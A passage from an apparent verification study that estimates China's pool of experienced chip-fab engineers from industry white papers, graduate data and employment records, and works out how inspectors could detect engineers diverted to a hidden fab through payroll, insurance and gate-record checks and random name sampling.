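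The Beyond Consulting figures are much lower because they describe a year of hiring instead of the whole workforce. *Demand for IC talent trends upward in 2024* (Li Jiaying, 2024) explains that the "supply" of 164,300 is the number of résumés submitted in 2022, including 47,300 from recent graduates. The demand of 199,300 is presumably the number of people companies wanted to recruit that year.

The white paper's totals imply a similar amount of hiring, allowing for differences in what the two sources count. According to DIGITIMES, the white paper put staff turnover in 2022 at 18 per cent. In a workforce of 570,700, that means about 103,000 people left their jobs, which is close to the 117,000 résumés that did not come from recent graduates. Replacing them and adding 73,000 people, a third of the three-year growth, would take about 176,000 recruits, about 12 per cent below Beyond Consulting's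 199,300.

The figure of 300,000 is harder to trace. Pan, in *China's semiconductor industry faces a growing talent shortage*, takes it from a Peking University report, according to which the shortage had doubled since 2015. Zhang (2026), in *芯片人才市场“两头难”*, was still repeating it in October 2026, citing a Shanghai training alliance that had quoted it from the white paper in May 2024. It may have begun as another forecast of growth, since 720,000 posts in 2020 minus the 400,000 people employed at the end of 2017 gives 320,000.

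More recent reports suggest that China has enough junior staff but too few experienced ones. In June 2026 Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of the industry association, said that there were basically enough low- and mid-level workers but not enough high-end talent. TechNode's *China's chip design progress in 2025* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about chip designers. Fabs may be worse off. Executives at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026 complained of a lack of foundry staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. Zhang describes employers choosing from hundreds of graduates while nearly a third of their advertisements ask for five to ten years' experience, and a secret fab would be competing for the same experienced workers.

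### From the whole industry to experienced fab engineers

The estimate below narrows the white paper's total in six steps. The first two use data from the white paper, the next two use the company and US figures from the section on staffing ratios, and the last two are guesses.

The total dates from the end of 2021 and first needs updating. If the workforce grows by 3 to 8 per cent a year from that date, it will reach between 660,000 and 840,000 people by the end of 2026. At the earlier rate of 5.6 per cent, it will reach about 750,000. Some companies have grown far faster. TrendForce (2026) reports figures for the memory maker CXMT that imply its workforce rose from about 15,300 to 22,400 in the year to June 2026.

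Manufacturing employed 31 per cent of the workforce in 2018, 34 per cent in 2019 and a forecast 35.5 per cent in 2022. Fab construction has continued since, so 35 per cent is a reasonable middle value, with a range of 32 to 40. That gives about 262,500 people. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT together employ about 50,000, which would leave more than 200,000 at other Chinese chipmakers and foreign-owned fabs. That remainder is large, and "manufacturing" may well include some people who have little to do with fabs.

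Engineers are probably 25 to 45 per cent of fab staff. The proportion of engineers with at least five years' experience is less certain. The ages of SMIC's research staff suggest about 60 per cent, but SMIC has grown by almost half in a year, so it must have many newcomers. DIGITIMES reports that 75 per cent of the people who left their jobs in 2022 had more than five years' experience, but rival companies compete hardest for experienced staff, who are therefore likely to be overrepresented among leavers. A range of 45 to 70 per cent allows for both problems.

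The estimate then adds between 10 and 50 per cent for experienced fab engineers who no longer work for a chipmaker.

The final step is to remove engineers whose experience is too far from advanced production. Someone who has spent ten years making power chips on 8-inch wafers knows a good deal about fabs but would need retraining to work on a 7-nanometre process. The white papers do not divide workers by process generation, so the range of 25 to 60 per cent is little more than a guess.

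| Step | Low | Middle | High | People after this step | Likely range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All chip staff, end of 2026 | 650,000 | 750,000 | 850,000 | 750,000 | 650,000–850,000 |
| Share in manufacturing | 32% | 35% | 40% | 262,500 | 220,000–310,000 |
| Share who are engineers | 25% | 35% | 45% | 92,000 | 65,000–130,000 |
| Share with five years' experience | 45% | 60% | 70% | 55,000 | 37,000–83,000 |
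| Addition for those working elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 50% | 69,000 | 45,000–107,000 |
| Share suited to advanced production | 25% | 40% | 60% | 28,000 | 15,000–51,000 |

China would then have about 69,000 experienced fab engineers of every kind, and a specialist pool of about 28,000.

The last column assumes that each low-to-high range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value and that the errors are independent. Because the steps multiply, their errors combine as ratios. For each step, r is half the natural logarithm of the high value divided by the low one, using 1.1 and 1.5 for the addition. The combined error R is then:

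R² = r₁² + r₂² + … + r₆²

The likely range runs from the middle estimate divided by e^R to the middle estimate multiplied by e^R. Here R is 0.62 and e^R is 1.85, so the true pool could plausibly be almost twice the middle estimate or little more than half of it. If every error were in the same direction, the estimate could be as low as 6,000 or as high as 96,000.

The final step contributes half of R², and the share of engineers almost a quarter. The size of the whole industry contributes only 5 per cent, so a perfect national headcount would barely narrow the range. Inspectors would gain more from a modest survey of which processes fab engineers had worked on and for how long.

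They would also have to decide how strictly to require experience with advanced chips. SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at the end of 2025 implied about 1,100 engineers, of whom perhaps 700 had five years' experience. Those 700 equal about one-fortieth of the 28,000. A secret fab could operate with a few dozen people from the smaller group and fill most posts from the larger one. Inspectors could list the smaller group by name, but a national survey would not help them find its members.

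The middle-case hidden fab in the previous section needed 110 experienced specialists, or 0.4 per cent of the estimated pool. Rounding at any step in the table could change the estimate by at least that much.

### People the surveys may leave out

A survey of chip companies can easily miss engineers at military and research institutes. Some institutes of China's state-owned defence electronics group run small production lines, and it is unclear whether the white papers include these institutes. The estimate adds people who work outside chipmakers, but it may add too few if the institutes employ many engineers.

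If inspectors left the same 5,000 institute engineers out of both the specialist pool and other known work, the two omissions would cancel, and the state could then move those engineers into a hidden fab without changing any figure in the balance. An agreement would therefore need to cover the institutes explicitly, even if it let inspectors see only a total headcount for each one.

The survey may also miss workers at companies that already operate in secrecy. Huawei's own fabs and the toolmaker it set up would have had little reason to describe their staff to a survey that foreign governments read.

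### What better statistics look like

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs from reports that nearly all employers must file for unemployment insurance. It also surveys employers about the occupations within each industry and publishes standard errors for the results. Inspectors with equivalent figures for China would know what the count covered and roughly how wrong it might be. They can't learn either of these from the total in a white paper.

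Even these statistics would not give the size of the specialist pool. The bureau classifies engineers mostly by discipline, so a process engineer might appear as a chemical, electrical, materials or industrial engineer, and it does not record how long they have worked in a fab. Good job counts have not produced agreement about shortages either. Huxiu's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026) notes that the US industry's much-quoted shortage of 67,000 by 2030 comes from a 2023 model that assumed about 115,000 new jobs, not from a new count. A 2026 employer survey by McKinsey and two partners put the gap at up to 157,000, according to TMTPost's *报告显示：美半导体行业面临高技能人才短缺*. Shortage figures depend on forecasts in both countries, so inspectors should leave them out of the balance.

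Taiwan's industry ministry is more open about its definitions. The Industrial Development Administration's *IC 設計產業 2025-2027 專業人才需求推估調查* (2024), a forecast of demand for chip designers, identifies the official industry code it uses and the institute that ran the survey. It also names companies among the 19 that replied. These details let readers see that the sample is small and that the code, which covers chip manufacturing as a whole, is too broad for a study of designers.

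The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security's *集成电路工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准* (2021) already gives integrated-circuit engineers their own occupation code, 2-02-09-06, and divides them into junior, intermediate and senior levels. If employers had to report each worker's code, site and years in the job, inspectors could replace three of the steps above with a count. They would still need to separate fab engineers from designers, and the state would still control the records.

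### Who gains from the numbers

Most organisations behind these reports benefit if China appears short of chip workers. CCID launched the 2019–2020 white paper at an event that also opened a training centre in Nanjing. The industry association, a state research institute and the local district administration co-hosted the event, according to China Electronics News's *企业在IC人才培养中应进一步发挥作用* (2020). The China head of the trade association SEMI said there that talent was seriously lacking, although the white paper found that the shortage was easing.

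JW Insights has a more direct interest. Yuan's *JW Insights releases 2022 China IC Talents Report, showing huge demand gap* quotes a manager there promoting its service for matching graduates with companies, and the firm held job fairs in four cities that autumn. Yuan, in *JW Insights*, reports that the firm warned job seekers in January 2023 that chip companies were cutting their hiring plans. Five months later, it reported a shortage of 200,000. Both could be true if companies wanted experienced engineers and were turning graduates away, but the headline figure did not separate the two groups.

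These incentives mainly distort forecasts of demand, which the engineer balance does not use. They probably have little effect on the headcount, though a publisher who wanted to report a larger shortage could also do so by undercounting the people already employed.

An agreement would give the state a much stronger reason to undercount. Removing 10,000 engineers from a total of 750,000 would lower it by 1.3 per cent, far less than a normal year's growth, so nobody could detect the change from the total alone. Inspectors could compare the total with company filings and city reports, which the state would then have to alter as well. This check would work better for large listed companies than for private ones, and better for a sudden cut than for an undercount that began years before the agreement.

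A state could also stop publishing its workforce total. Inspectors would then have to project the last total forward. If growth were between 3 and 8 per cent a year, the highest estimate after ten years would be 1.6 times the lowest. That range is wide, but narrower than the present uncertainty about what share of fab staff are engineers, where the highest value is 1.8 times the lowest. Stopping publication would also be weak evidence of concealment, because China's national total has already gone years without a widely reported update, even though no agreement gave China a reason to hide it.

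The survey replies would be more useful to inspectors than the published totals, especially if they list staff by occupation and experience. Inspectors could ask for the replies to the 2022 survey, which predate any agreement. CCID could alter the replies it holds, but some of the 2,000 companies may have kept copies, and inspectors could ask a random sample of the companies for theirs.

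## University output and growth of the pool

The specialist pool changes every year as recruits gain experience and older engineers leave. China has spent two decades trying to enlarge it, mostly by opening new courses and colleges. To project an old headcount forward, inspectors would need to know how many graduates start work in fabs each year and how many are still there five years later. Chinese universities publish a good deal about who enrols, but much less about where graduates work.

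### New colleges and new courses

China introduced an undergraduate major in chip design in 2003. In 2020 it separated integrated circuits from electronic science and made the field a first-level discipline, the same rank as physics and chemistry. According to Simon, in *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, this gives universities an approved framework for writing a curriculum, hiring professors and recruiting students.

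Tsinghua University opened a school of integrated circuits in April 2021. Peking University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology opened theirs a day apart later that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Peking University joins China’s semiconductor push with new school dedicated to chips*. Fudan University belongs to a network of 28 "demonstration" microelectronics colleges that the government selected between 2015 and 2019. Newer entrants include Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, which specializes in meteorology and founded a chip college in 2023.

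The most recent enrolment figures cover single provinces and universities. *Guangdong to upgrade its educational resources* (Zheng and Li, 2025) describes Guangdong as one of China's three major chip hubs. The province has more than 10,000 students of integrated circuits and related fields, four times as many as in 2022, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The number of undergraduate majors rose from 7 to 23 over the same period.

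The University of Science and Technology Beijing added 90 undergraduate places in 2026, all in new materials, chips and AI, according to the Henan government's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026). The university's new chip design major takes 30 students. Xinhua's *China adds new university majors to support national strategic needs* (2026) reports that Sichuan University has permission to offer China's first major in semiconductor process and equipment. If the course takes the usual four years and starts in 2026, its first students will graduate in 2030 and have five years' experience in 2035.

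Vocational colleges mainly add technicians. Even Zhengzhou Automotive Engineering Vocational College published a chip technology curriculum in 2025 (*集成电路技术专业人才培养方案*). A hidden fab would probably have little trouble finding technicians to train.

Companies do much of the remaining training. Zhang reports that SMIC, the toolmaker Naura and a CXMT company set industrial problems for universities to work on at a centre in Beijing. Nanjing Integrated Circuit University, founded in 2020, awards certificates instead of degrees, and its teachers are senior engineers from local firms. Simon also describes a boom in commercial schools that offer courses of several months, but these mostly teach chip design and verification, so they add few fab engineers.

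### What happens to a graduating class

About 210,000 people graduated in integrated circuits or related subjects in 2020, but only 13.8 per cent of them, or about 29,000, joined the chip industry. That is close to the 30,000 a year given in a 2018 report. Simon and a news article on Tsinghua University's website both give the 2020 numbers, but they appear to take them from the same industry report.

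"Related subjects" must cover far more than chip courses. Guangdong is one of the country's main chip regions, but even after a fourfold expansion its 10,000 students, on courses of three or four years, would produce about 3,000 graduates a year, or 1.4 per cent of the 210,000 total. That total also includes some people twice, because a student who takes a bachelor's degree and then a master's graduates twice but can join the industry only once. More than 65 per cent of the undergraduates covered by Xi'an Jiaotong University's *2021年毕业生就业质量报告* (2021) went on to further study. At Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, all 17 graduates of the chip school did so in 2025, according to XJTLU's *2025届国内统招本科毕业生就业质量报告* (2026). The low entry rate is therefore weaker evidence of students' interest in chips than it first appears.

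Other estimates of the intake are higher. Simon says elsewhere that 15 to 20 per cent of related graduates find jobs in the industry, which would be 30,000 to 40,000 people a year. Simon also cites the recruitment firm 51job, which counted 67,000 campus recruits in 2021 and 236,000 recruits from the wider job market. Together, these recruits would equal more than half of the industry's 570,700 staff, so 51job was probably using a broader definition of the industry.

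Most of these recruits do not want to work in a fab. Li cites a JW Insights survey in which more than 70 per cent of 2024 chip graduates hoped to go into design. Some may have taken other jobs, since Beyond Consulting expected design companies to cut staff and manufacturers to face a shortage of workers. Students' preferences may be changing too. DIGITIMES's *China's AI talent demand spreads into chips, rare earths, and new materials* (2026) reports that the relative pay of computer science and software graduates is falling as strategic industries draw more of the talent. Fu Fangjian of Singapore Management University says that many graduates now see manufacturing as a chance to work on advanced technology. The estimate below assumes that 30 per cent of recruits become fab engineers. The true share could be lower, because some of the graduates who did not choose design will become packaging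 engineers or toolmakers.

The time graduates need to become useful depends on the job. Karsten and Koslosky report that new engineers in the United States need one to two years of extra training, which is roughly what a newcomer needs to do ordinary work under supervision in a fab that is already running. Wang Pan, the co-founder of a Chinese chip company, told Zhang that becoming a mature engineer takes three to five years of project experience. Li cites a recruiter who found the worst shortage among people with at least seven or eight years of experience.

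| Stage | Share of the previous stage | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Graduates in related subjects | – | 210,000 |
| Join the chip industry | 13.8% | 29,000 |
| Become fab engineers | 30% | 8,700 |
| Still fab engineers after five years | 70% | 6,050 |
| Suited to advanced production | 40% | 2,400 |

The last two shares are assumptions, and the 40 per cent is the same guess used to estimate the whole pool. A hidden fab that needed 110 experienced specialists would take fewer than 5 per cent of those a single graduating class eventually produces.

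### A five-year model

A simple model treats the experienced engineers as a stock, with one flow in and two flows out:

S(next year) = S × (1 − l − r) + E × (1 − a)⁵

S is the number of fab engineers with at least five years' experience. E is the number of fab engineers who started five years earlier, and a is the share of them who left in each of those five years. Each year, a share l of experienced engineers change career or emigrate, and a share r retire.

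The model starts with the 69,000 experienced fab engineers estimated for the end of 2026 and 8,700 recruits a year. It sets a at 7 per cent, l at 4 per cent and r at 2 per cent, all of which are guesses. The white papers' 18 per cent turnover is a poor substitute because it includes people who moved between chip companies. Karsten and Koslosky describe American chipmakers hiring in booms and laying people off in slumps, so the real rates probably vary from year to year. If engineers' ages were spread evenly between 30 and 60, about 3.3 per cent would retire each year. China's workforce is probably younger than that, so the model uses 2 per cent.

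The middle column of the table uses the 13.8 per cent entry rate, and the next column uses 14.8 per cent.

| End of year | Experienced engineers | With the higher entry rate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 70,900 | 71,300 | 400 |
| 2028 | 72,700 | 73,600 | 900 |
| 2029 | 74,400 | 75,600 | 1,200 |
| 2030 | 76,000 | 77,600 | 1,600 |
| 2031 | 77,500 | 79,400 | 1,900 |

An error of one point in the entry rate thus leads to an error of 1,900 people after five years. About 800 of them would be suited to advanced production, enough to staff seven hidden fabs of the smaller kind. The error keeps growing because each new group arrives before most of the previous one has left. Errors in the other assumptions distort the estimate as much or more.

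| Change to one assumption | Extra experienced engineers at end of 2031 | Suited to advanced production |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entry rate of 20% instead of 13.8% | 12,100 | 4,800 |
| 40% of recruits become fab engineers instead of 30% | 8,900 | 3,600 |
| Later losses of 5% a year instead of 6% | 3,300 | 1,300 |
| 10% more graduates | 2,700 | 1,100 |
| Early losses of 6% a year instead of 7% | 1,500 | 600 |

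Estimating the intake from the number of jobs gives about 11,000 recruits a year, compared with 8,700 from the graduate figures. If fabs employ 92,000 engineers and that number grows by 5.6 per cent a year, they need about 5,200 more each year. At the model's rates, they also need about 5,900 to replace those who leave or retire. Using 11,000 for every year would raise the result for 2031 from 77,500 to about 84,700.

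The missing 2,300 recruits might be physicists and chemists whose degrees do not count as related, or the 30 per cent might be too low. Fabs have been hiring more graduates relative to their size. At the end of 2019, 47.7 per cent of SMIC's staff had no bachelor's degree, according to another article on Tsinghua University's website. By the end of 2025 the share had fallen to 24 per cent.

The five-year delay helps inspectors because a state that doubled its university places now could not enlarge the experienced pool before 2032. Everyone who will reach five years' experience between 2027 and 2031 had already started work by the end of 2026. Inspectors could also ask declared fabs when each of their engineers joined, instead of guessing the intake. They would then need graduate numbers only for people who did not go to a declared fab.

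That advantage depends on keeping the threshold at five years. Lowering it to three would immediately add about 13,500 people to the experienced pool, far more than most of the errors in the table would add in five years. A state could reasonably argue that three years is enough for some jobs, and that may be true.

### What outsiders can see

Chinese universities publish surprisingly detailed information about their chip students. Peking University's *集成电路学院2026年博士招生拟录取公示名单* (2025) lists each doctoral student whom the chip school plans to admit, with their scores and whether they are committed to an employer. The university's guide to its master's programme divides the subject into four specialisms and names the supervisors in each. Only one specialism focuses on devices and manufacturing processes, and it has 18 doctoral supervisors. Inspectors could use such lists to estimate how many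 process specialists a university trains and to learn who taught them.

Training equipment is another clue. Simon reports that many institutions have no pilot equipment or production line for students to practise on, but the government has given a few universities grants for training platforms that they share with industry, including 470 million yuan for Fudan and about 341 million for Huazhong. These grants could pay for a small training line, and inspectors could ask to see what each university had bought. A university that trained many process engineers without sending them to any declared fab would warrant closer inspection.

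The most useful record is probably the one the state keeps on each graduate. Under a 2023 Education Ministry rule, graduates must register where they are going before they can complete the formalities for leaving. The University of Science and Technology of China's *@全体 2025 届毕业生 毕业去向登记和档案转递指南来啦！请收好* says that their personnel files will not move smoothly to the next institution until they register. The guide covers undergraduates and postgraduates, including students with a prior commitment to an employer.

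With access to this register, inspectors could follow a whole class instead of estimating entry rates. They would still have to trust the state's copy, although they could compare samples with universities' own records or ask the graduates. The rule is also too recent to help with today's specialists, since people who graduated in 2023 will not have five years' experience until 2028. The register also mainly records a graduate's first destination. The university asks graduates to report later changes, but they are required to register only when they leave.

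### What the records hide

A graduate's first destination can be too vague to be useful. Huanqiu's *多措并举 积极拓展就业空间* (2025) reports that Huawei planned to hire more than 10,000 graduates that year, in over 60 kinds of job. That hiring total exceeds the model's entire yearly intake of fab engineers. Huawei makes phones, writes software and has its own fabs, so a first destination of "Huawei" gives little indication of whether a graduate works on a production line.

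Defence employers are even harder to observe. The 28 demonstration colleges include the National University of Defense Technology, which is also one of three military universities among the 42 in Simon's ranking of electronics departments. Other universities with defence links have recently added chip courses. Harbin Engineering University, which works on naval equipment and nuclear power, opened a chip institute in December 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Focus on the independent research and development of "marine chips* (2025). Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *南京航空航天大学2025级集成电路复合创新班建设与管理办法* sets up a special class of about 20 students to meet the needs of aviation and space. Twenty students a year would barely affect a national survey, but over five years they would add up to about 100, more than half of the 180 engineers a small hidden fab needs.

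Civilian universities also supply defence employers. Peking University offers awards to graduates who go where the state most needs them and encourages some to take defence work, according to Huanqiu's *稳就业 高校在行动*. Xi'an Jiaotong University sent 21.8 per cent of its employed graduates in 2021 to major state companies and research institutes. Its summary mentions defence but gives no separate figure for it. A hidden fab could recruit through the same channels without making the published totals look odd, but none of this hiring suggests that one exists, since these employers need engineers for many other reasons.

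Other recruits have degrees whose titles do not identify them as chip engineers. Peking University offers doctorates in chip devices and manufacturing outside its chip school, under the general heading of "electronic information". Shanghai University's *集成电路工程微专业人才培养方案* (2025) describes a two-year, 22-credit course that prepares students of other subjects for chip manufacturing as well as design. A chemist who took it would probably still appear in national statistics as a chemist. Simon thinks that China relies more on specialised microelectronics degrees than the United States does, which would keep this group fairly small. However, the 2,300 recruits missing from the graduate figures suggest that it could still number in the thousands.

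Movement between jobs matters less than university output. The Japan Science and Technology Agency reports that about 70 per cent of design engineers who change jobs stay with design companies, and about 10 per cent go into chip manufacturing. Those who move into manufacturing know how chips work but would still have to learn to make them, so they should count as recruits.

### Whether growth defeats the count

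The case against counting is that the pool grows while the hidden fab's needs stay the same. Suppose fabs doubled their annual hiring of engineers from 2027. The first of the extra hires would reach five years' experience in 2032, and by the end of 2036 there would be about 110,500 experienced engineers instead of 83,700. The number suited to advanced production would rise from 28,000 today to about 44,000 if the share stayed at 40 per cent. The 110 specialists in a hidden fab would then make up 0.25 per cent of that group, down from 0.4 per cent now, so a count too imprecise to find them in 2026 would be even less likely to do so in 2036.

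However, graduates gain experience only in production-line jobs, and the number of those jobs depends on how many fabs China builds. If universities doubled their output and fabs hired no more people, the share of graduates hired would halve. Li and Zhang both describe something like this already happening, with more applicants competing for fewer junior posts. Doubling recruitment would therefore require a large expansion of declared fabs, and those fabs would need experienced engineers to run the new lines and teach the recruits.

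Declared fabs are also likely to absorb advanced engineers faster than the general pool grows. The forecast growth in SMIC's advanced capacity between the end of 2025 and 2027 implies nearly 80 per cent more engineers there, while the model's pool grows by less than 3 per cent in 2027. Zhang reports that job advertisements asking for five to ten years' experience rose by 26.4 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, faster than in any other experience band, and that those for semiconductor equipment engineers rose by 82.7 per cent. Advertisements are a poor measure of staff numbers, but these increases are consistent with an industry that has plenty of graduates but too few people to lead them.

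The second argument is more convincing for the most senior engineers than for the rest of the fab's staff. SMIC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2023, so nobody can have five years' experience of running that process at volume before 2028. If 6 per cent of the 1,100 engineers estimated for the end of 2025 leave each year, about 800 will have that experience by the end of 2030. At the same rate, about 1,500 of the 2,000 engineers expected in 2027 will have it by the end of 2032. A hidden fab that took 30 of them to lead its teams would remove 4 per cent of the group in 2030 and 2 per cent in 2032. SMIC could absorb the loss more easily each year, but inspectors could still list all 1,500 people by name.

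## Employment records and headcounts at declared fabs

A list of experienced engineers is only useful if the people on it work where their employer says they do. If a state moves 110 experienced engineers to a hidden fab but keeps their names on a declared fab's staff list, they will all appear to be accounted for, even if inspectors have estimated the total number of specialists accurately.

Reporting too few people would be a mistake for that state, because everyone left off the list becomes an unaccounted specialist. Underreporting staff makes more sense for a declared fab that produces more than it reports. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month with 3,750 people could report 40,000 wafers and 3,000 people, and its staffing ratio would still be an ordinary 75 people per 1,000 monthly wafer starts. The other 750 people could be on an agency's payroll. Inspectors therefore have to check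 both for listed employees who don't work at the fab and for people who work there but aren't listed.

### The records an employee leaves

Several offices keep employment records for their own reasons, such as collecting tax. In China, a fab employee normally appears in four of these records, and a public company filing gives a fifth headcount.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it counts | Known errors |
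|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The company; its bank has the payments | People the company paid that month | Omits agency workers and visiting engineers; includes leavers owed final pay |
| Income tax | Tax offices | People whose pay the company reported | Mostly the same as payroll |
| Social insurance | Local insurance offices | People for whom the company paid contributions | Omits rehired retirees and late joiners; includes recent leavers |
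| Housing fund | Local fund centres | People for whom the company paid into a housing account | Omits many foreign staff |
| Annual filing | Market regulator, on a public website | Number of insured people | One total a year, without names |

A company writes its own payroll, so inspectors would want to compare it with the bank's record of who received the money. Income tax records add an outside check, because Chinese employers report the pay of every employee, including those who owe no tax. Employees can look up which companies claim to be paying them. This exposes a company that uses a stranger's identity, but an engineer who has agreed to be falsely listed as an employee will not report it.

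Matching people across the records is fairly easy because a person's identity card number is also their social insurance number, as a Chinese accountancy exam guide explains. But tax offices now collect social insurance contributions too, so a match between tax and social insurance records may only show that one office copied its own data.

### How far the records disagree

The best measurement comes from CXMT's prospectus (2025), which compares the memory maker's headcount with its insurance and housing fund payments on four dates.

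| Date | Staff | Social insurance | Difference from staff | Housing fund | Difference from staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2022 | 8,303 | 8,223 | −80 (−1.0%) | 7,694 | −609 (−7.3%) |
| End of 2023 | 9,605 | 9,608 | +3 (0.0%) | 9,202 | −403 (−4.2%) |
| End of 2024 | 13,858 | 13,901 | +43 (+0.3%) | 13,510 | −348 (−2.5%) |
| June 2025 | 15,300 | 15,378 | +78 (+0.5%) | 14,918 | −382 (−2.5%) |

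The social insurance count stays within 1 per cent of the headcount, even though the workforce nearly doubled, making it far more accurate than any national survey of chip workers. The housing fund count is less accurate for the total but useful as a second check on individuals.

CXMT gives ordinary reasons for the gaps. It does not pay contributions for retired people it has rehired. Some new employees started after the monthly deadline, or their previous employer had already paid for them. Some employees left after CXMT had paid for them. It also employs people from Taiwan and abroad. Only the departures can raise the insurance count above the headcount, so at least 78 people must have left in June 2025.

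More than 78 names probably failed to match. If 300 people had left and 222 others were uninsured for the reasons above, the totals would still differ by 78, but 522 names would fail to match. A state could hide 110 engineers among them without changing either total much. Inspectors therefore need to compare the lists person by person and ask about each mismatch. Most mismatches should disappear the following month.

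CXMT is also a favourable case, since a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to tidy its records. Smaller employers are less careful. 51社保's *2020中国企业社保白皮书* (2020), a survey by a payroll-services firm, found that only 31 per cent of companies fully complied with the rules on the pay figure used to calculate contributions. This finding concerns misreported pay rather than hidden employees, but it means that inspectors should not estimate a headcount by dividing a company's contributions by its average pay. The exam guide gives another reason not to do so. If a company fails to declare what it owes, the office charges it 110 per cent of the previous month's payment, so contributions can rise by a tenth when nobody has joined.

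Chinese officials can check these records under the *社会保险稽核办法* (2003), the national rules for social insurance audits, which let them demand staffing, wage and accounting records, copy them, and take photographs. But the audits are meant to collect every contribution due. An employer that pays contributions for someone who does not work there costs the fund nothing, so auditors have little reason to look for inflated headcounts.

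### The public filing

Outsiders can already see how many people a company insures, because a notice from the State Administration for Industry and Commerce and two other agencies (2016) has required companies to publish this number since the 2016 reporting year. Companies must also report their contribution base, payments and arrears to the authorities, but can choose whether to publish them.

Each company files separately, so the filings give more detail than a group's annual report. All 19,952 SMIC employees work for subsidiaries of the group's listed company. Its report names nine of these subsidiaries in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen. Inspectors could add up their filings to check the group total, and use a sudden change at one subsidiary to decide which city to visit. Branches must publish their parent company's registration code, which makes them harder to overlook.

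The regulator audits some of the filings. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *企业公示信息抽查办法* (2025) requires it to draw at least 3 per cent of companies at random. If the draws are independent, a given company has about a 26 per cent chance of selection over ten years:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

That inspection rate is too low to deter a determined state, which controls the regulator anyway. But the rules let officials draw companies for inspection by industry, size and region, so an agreement could require a check of every declared fab each year without a new procedure. Officials can already visit a company's premises, ask for its accounts and hire outside auditors.

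### Agency workers and borrowed employers

Agency staff are hard to count because they work at one company and are employed by another. According to the exam guide, when an agency sends workers to another region, its branch there pays their insurance, or if it has no branch there, the company where they work pays on the agency's behalf. Two fabs with identical workforces could therefore report different numbers of insured people if only one of them uses an agency with a local branch.

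The agencies' reports could resolve this. The human resources bureau of Xuchang (2026), a city in Henan, requires agencies to report how many workers they send to each company, for how long and to which posts. Xuchang is not a chip centre, but the bureau cites national licensing rules, so similar reports should exist in cities with fabs. An inspector could add the agency workers to the fab's list, counting anyone on both only once.

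The fab's visitor log and the machine makers' service reports should show when the makers' engineers visited and which machines they repaired. If 40 of these engineers work at a fab every day for a year, inspectors should count them there, whichever company pays them.

If a payroll-services firm pays insurance contributions in its own name, an experienced etching engineer will appear in the records as an employee of a payroll office. A hidden fab could insure its staff this way, but the change of employer would itself be suspicious, because the insurance record keeps each person's history.

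Those histories may be more useful to inspectors than any current headcount. Inspectors could ask for everyone who has at least five years of contributions from a declared fab but no longer works there. They would get a list of former fab engineers and technicians, with each person's last known employer. The list would replace much of the guesswork about career changers, though it would miss people who learned the trade abroad or at an institute outside the ordinary system.

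### Why clean records are not enough

A state could lend some of a declared fab's engineers to a secret fab and keep them on the declared fab's payroll, which would pad the headcount without falsifying any records. These engineers exist, have the right degrees, and receive salaries from which the declared fab deducts tax and insurance. Matching the payroll against other records would catch invented employees but not these engineers.

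Staying on the old payroll also suits the engineer. Under CXMT's second employee share plan, no more than 20 per cent of an award unlocks each year, and the company normally takes back the locked part when someone leaves. Secondment to a secret project avoids that loss, and also avoids the record of departure that an official resignation would create.

Inspectors therefore have to establish where people spend their working days. This is easier at a fab than at most workplaces because few people can do their whole job elsewhere. Entrance gates record arrivals and departures, and the cleanroom, the filtered hall where the machines stand, usually has its own badge readers. Engineers also leave records when they sign off repairs, approve changes to recipes or attend training. SMIC recorded more than 500,000 attendances at training sessions in 2025, about 25 per employee.

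Gate records are the most useful of these because everyone passes through the gates. They must cover every exit, including tunnels, loading bays and bridges to neighbouring buildings. Inspectors would also want their own counter at each gate, since the company could edit its logs or have one person carry several badges. Cleanroom logs cover fewer people because some process and yield engineers spend most of the day at a desk looking at measurements. A month without a cleanroom visit is therefore weak evidence that an engineer has stopped working at the fab.

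A surprise count of everyone on site can fail to reveal false names on a staff list. Suppose a fab lists 5,000 people. Half work weekdays, and the other half belong to four equal crews that take turns to cover the day and night. On a weekday afternoon, 62.5 per cent are scheduled to work. If a tenth of those are ill, on holiday or travelling, inspectors should find about 2,810 people. If 250 of the listed names were false, they would find about 2,670. The shortfall of 140 would not stand out, because an error of only three percentage points in the expected attendance changes the expected count by 150.

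### Checking names at random

Matching individual names to people is much more powerful. Suppose 5 per cent of the fab's 5,000 listed staff, or 250, are fictitious or work elsewhere. The chance that one randomly chosen name is good is 0.95, and the chance that 60 are all good is about 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

P(at least one false name) = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

Inspectors never draw the same name twice, which raises this figure very slightly, to 95.5 per cent. So 60 names are enough to detect padding on that scale, assuming that inspectors recognise every false name they draw.

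A careful state would pad its lists by less. The next table uses the sampling formula from the nuclear inspectors' handbook and the 110 experienced specialists who might staff a small hidden fab.

| List from which inspectors draw | Names on the list | False names | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One fab, heavy padding | 5,000 | 250 | 60 |
| One fab | 5,000 | 110 | 135 |
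| All CXMT staff | 15,300 | 110 | 412 |
| CXMT staff over 30 | 5,738 | 110 | 155 |
| All fab engineers in China (estimate) | 92,000 | 110 | about 2,500 |

The two CXMT rows show that inspectors can remove almost two-thirds of the names by leaving out employees under 30. This removes few specialists, because few people that young have five years' experience. Job titles would narrow the list further, if inspectors could trust them.

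Even 2,500 checks across a whole country would be a modest task for an inspectorate. But the calculation requires inspectors to draw names from one national list and visit whichever fabs those names are listed at. If they visited only ten of 40 fabs, and all the false names were at one fab, they would have a 25 per cent chance of visiting that fab, however many names they checked at the ten.

### Absent with a good excuse

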